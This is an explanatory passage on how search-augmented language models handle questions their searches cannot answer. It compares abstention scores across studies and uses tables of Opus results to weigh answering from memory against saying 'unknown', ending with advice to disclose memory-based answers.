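Researchers disagree about whether a model should answer from memory when its search finds nothing useful, and they score models differently as a result. Chandradevan and colleagues treat "unknown" as the desired response when the answer is missing from the index, though they count right answers from memory separately. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Search*, accept memory as a source. They gave 25 models 200 questions that required several linked facts from Wikipedia, such as who the father of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes is. If a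 model hadn't found one of the facts, they asked it about that fact separately, and if it answered correctly, they counted it as having that evidence.

Even by this more generous standard, many models rarely abstained when they should have. Song and colleagues scored abstention out of 100, combining how often a model abstained when it lacked the necessary facts with how often its abstentions were justified. GPT-5 scored 8.9, but this rests on a small sample because it lacked the necessary facts for only about 42 questions. Grok-4 scored 37.6 and answered the same share of questions correctly as GPT-5, 50.5%, so a model can abstain more sensibly without answering fewer questions correctly. Doubao-1.6-Flash had the best abstention score, 54.0, but answered only 13.5% of the questions correctly.

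The case for allowing answers from memory is that forbidding them throws away right answers. In the deleted-page test, Chandradevan and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to answer "unknown" if the search results contained no supporting evidence. With the ordinary tool, this changed Opus's results on Natural Questions as follows:

| Outcome | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
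| Said "unknown" | 1 | 55 |
| Wrong or hedged answer | 136 | 130 |
| Right answer from memory | 107 | 57 |
| No final answer | 13 | 15 |

The instruction removed 50 right answers but only six wrong ones. This is probably because many wrong answers came from irrelevant passages, which Opus treated as evidence, while its right answers came from memory, where the lack of evidence was easier to detect. Opus also didn't follow the instruction most of the time, even though none of the passages it received contained the right answer.

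Whether the instruction is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Opus gives 107 right answers and 136 wrong ones without the instruction, and 57 right and 130 wrong with it. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses λ points, as in the scoring of guesses described earlier, the instruction raises Opus's score only when λ is more than about eight. On the HotpotQA questions, where the instruction removed 37 right answers and 17 wrong ones, the threshold is about two.

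| Points lost for a wrong answer | Opus without the instruction | Opus with it | Always "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +107 | +57 | 0 |
| 1 | −29 | −73 | 0 |
| 9 | −1,117 | −1,113 | 0 |

The last column gives evidence against answering from memory. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a model that always said "unknown" on these questions would do better than Opus with or without the instruction. But that comparison depends on the strict scoring. If 15 of the 136 answers marked wrong were actually right, Opus without the instruction would do slightly better than that model, with 122 right and 121 wrong.

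Average scores also don't separate facts that stay the same from facts that change. The father of Laertes will always be the same, so a correct answer from memory stays correct, but a ferry fare can change at any time, and the model may have no information about the change. The test questions came from older collections built on Wikipedia, so the scores don't measure how often Opus would be right about current prices, officeholders or voting rules.

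When a search finds nothing useful, a model can give the answer it remembers and say that it came from memory. Saying so matters because someone who has turned on web search will probably assume that the answer came from a web page, especially if links appear beside it. Chandradevan and colleagues scored only a final answer of a few words, so their results don't show how often Opus told the user that it was relying on memory.

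A useful reply should therefore tell the user that the search didn't find the answer and that anything else comes from memory and may be out of date. For the ferry, the model could say that it couldn't find the current fare, that it remembers a return ticket costing £12, and that the passenger should check with the ferry company. It shouldn't attach a link to the £12 unless the linked page gives that fare.
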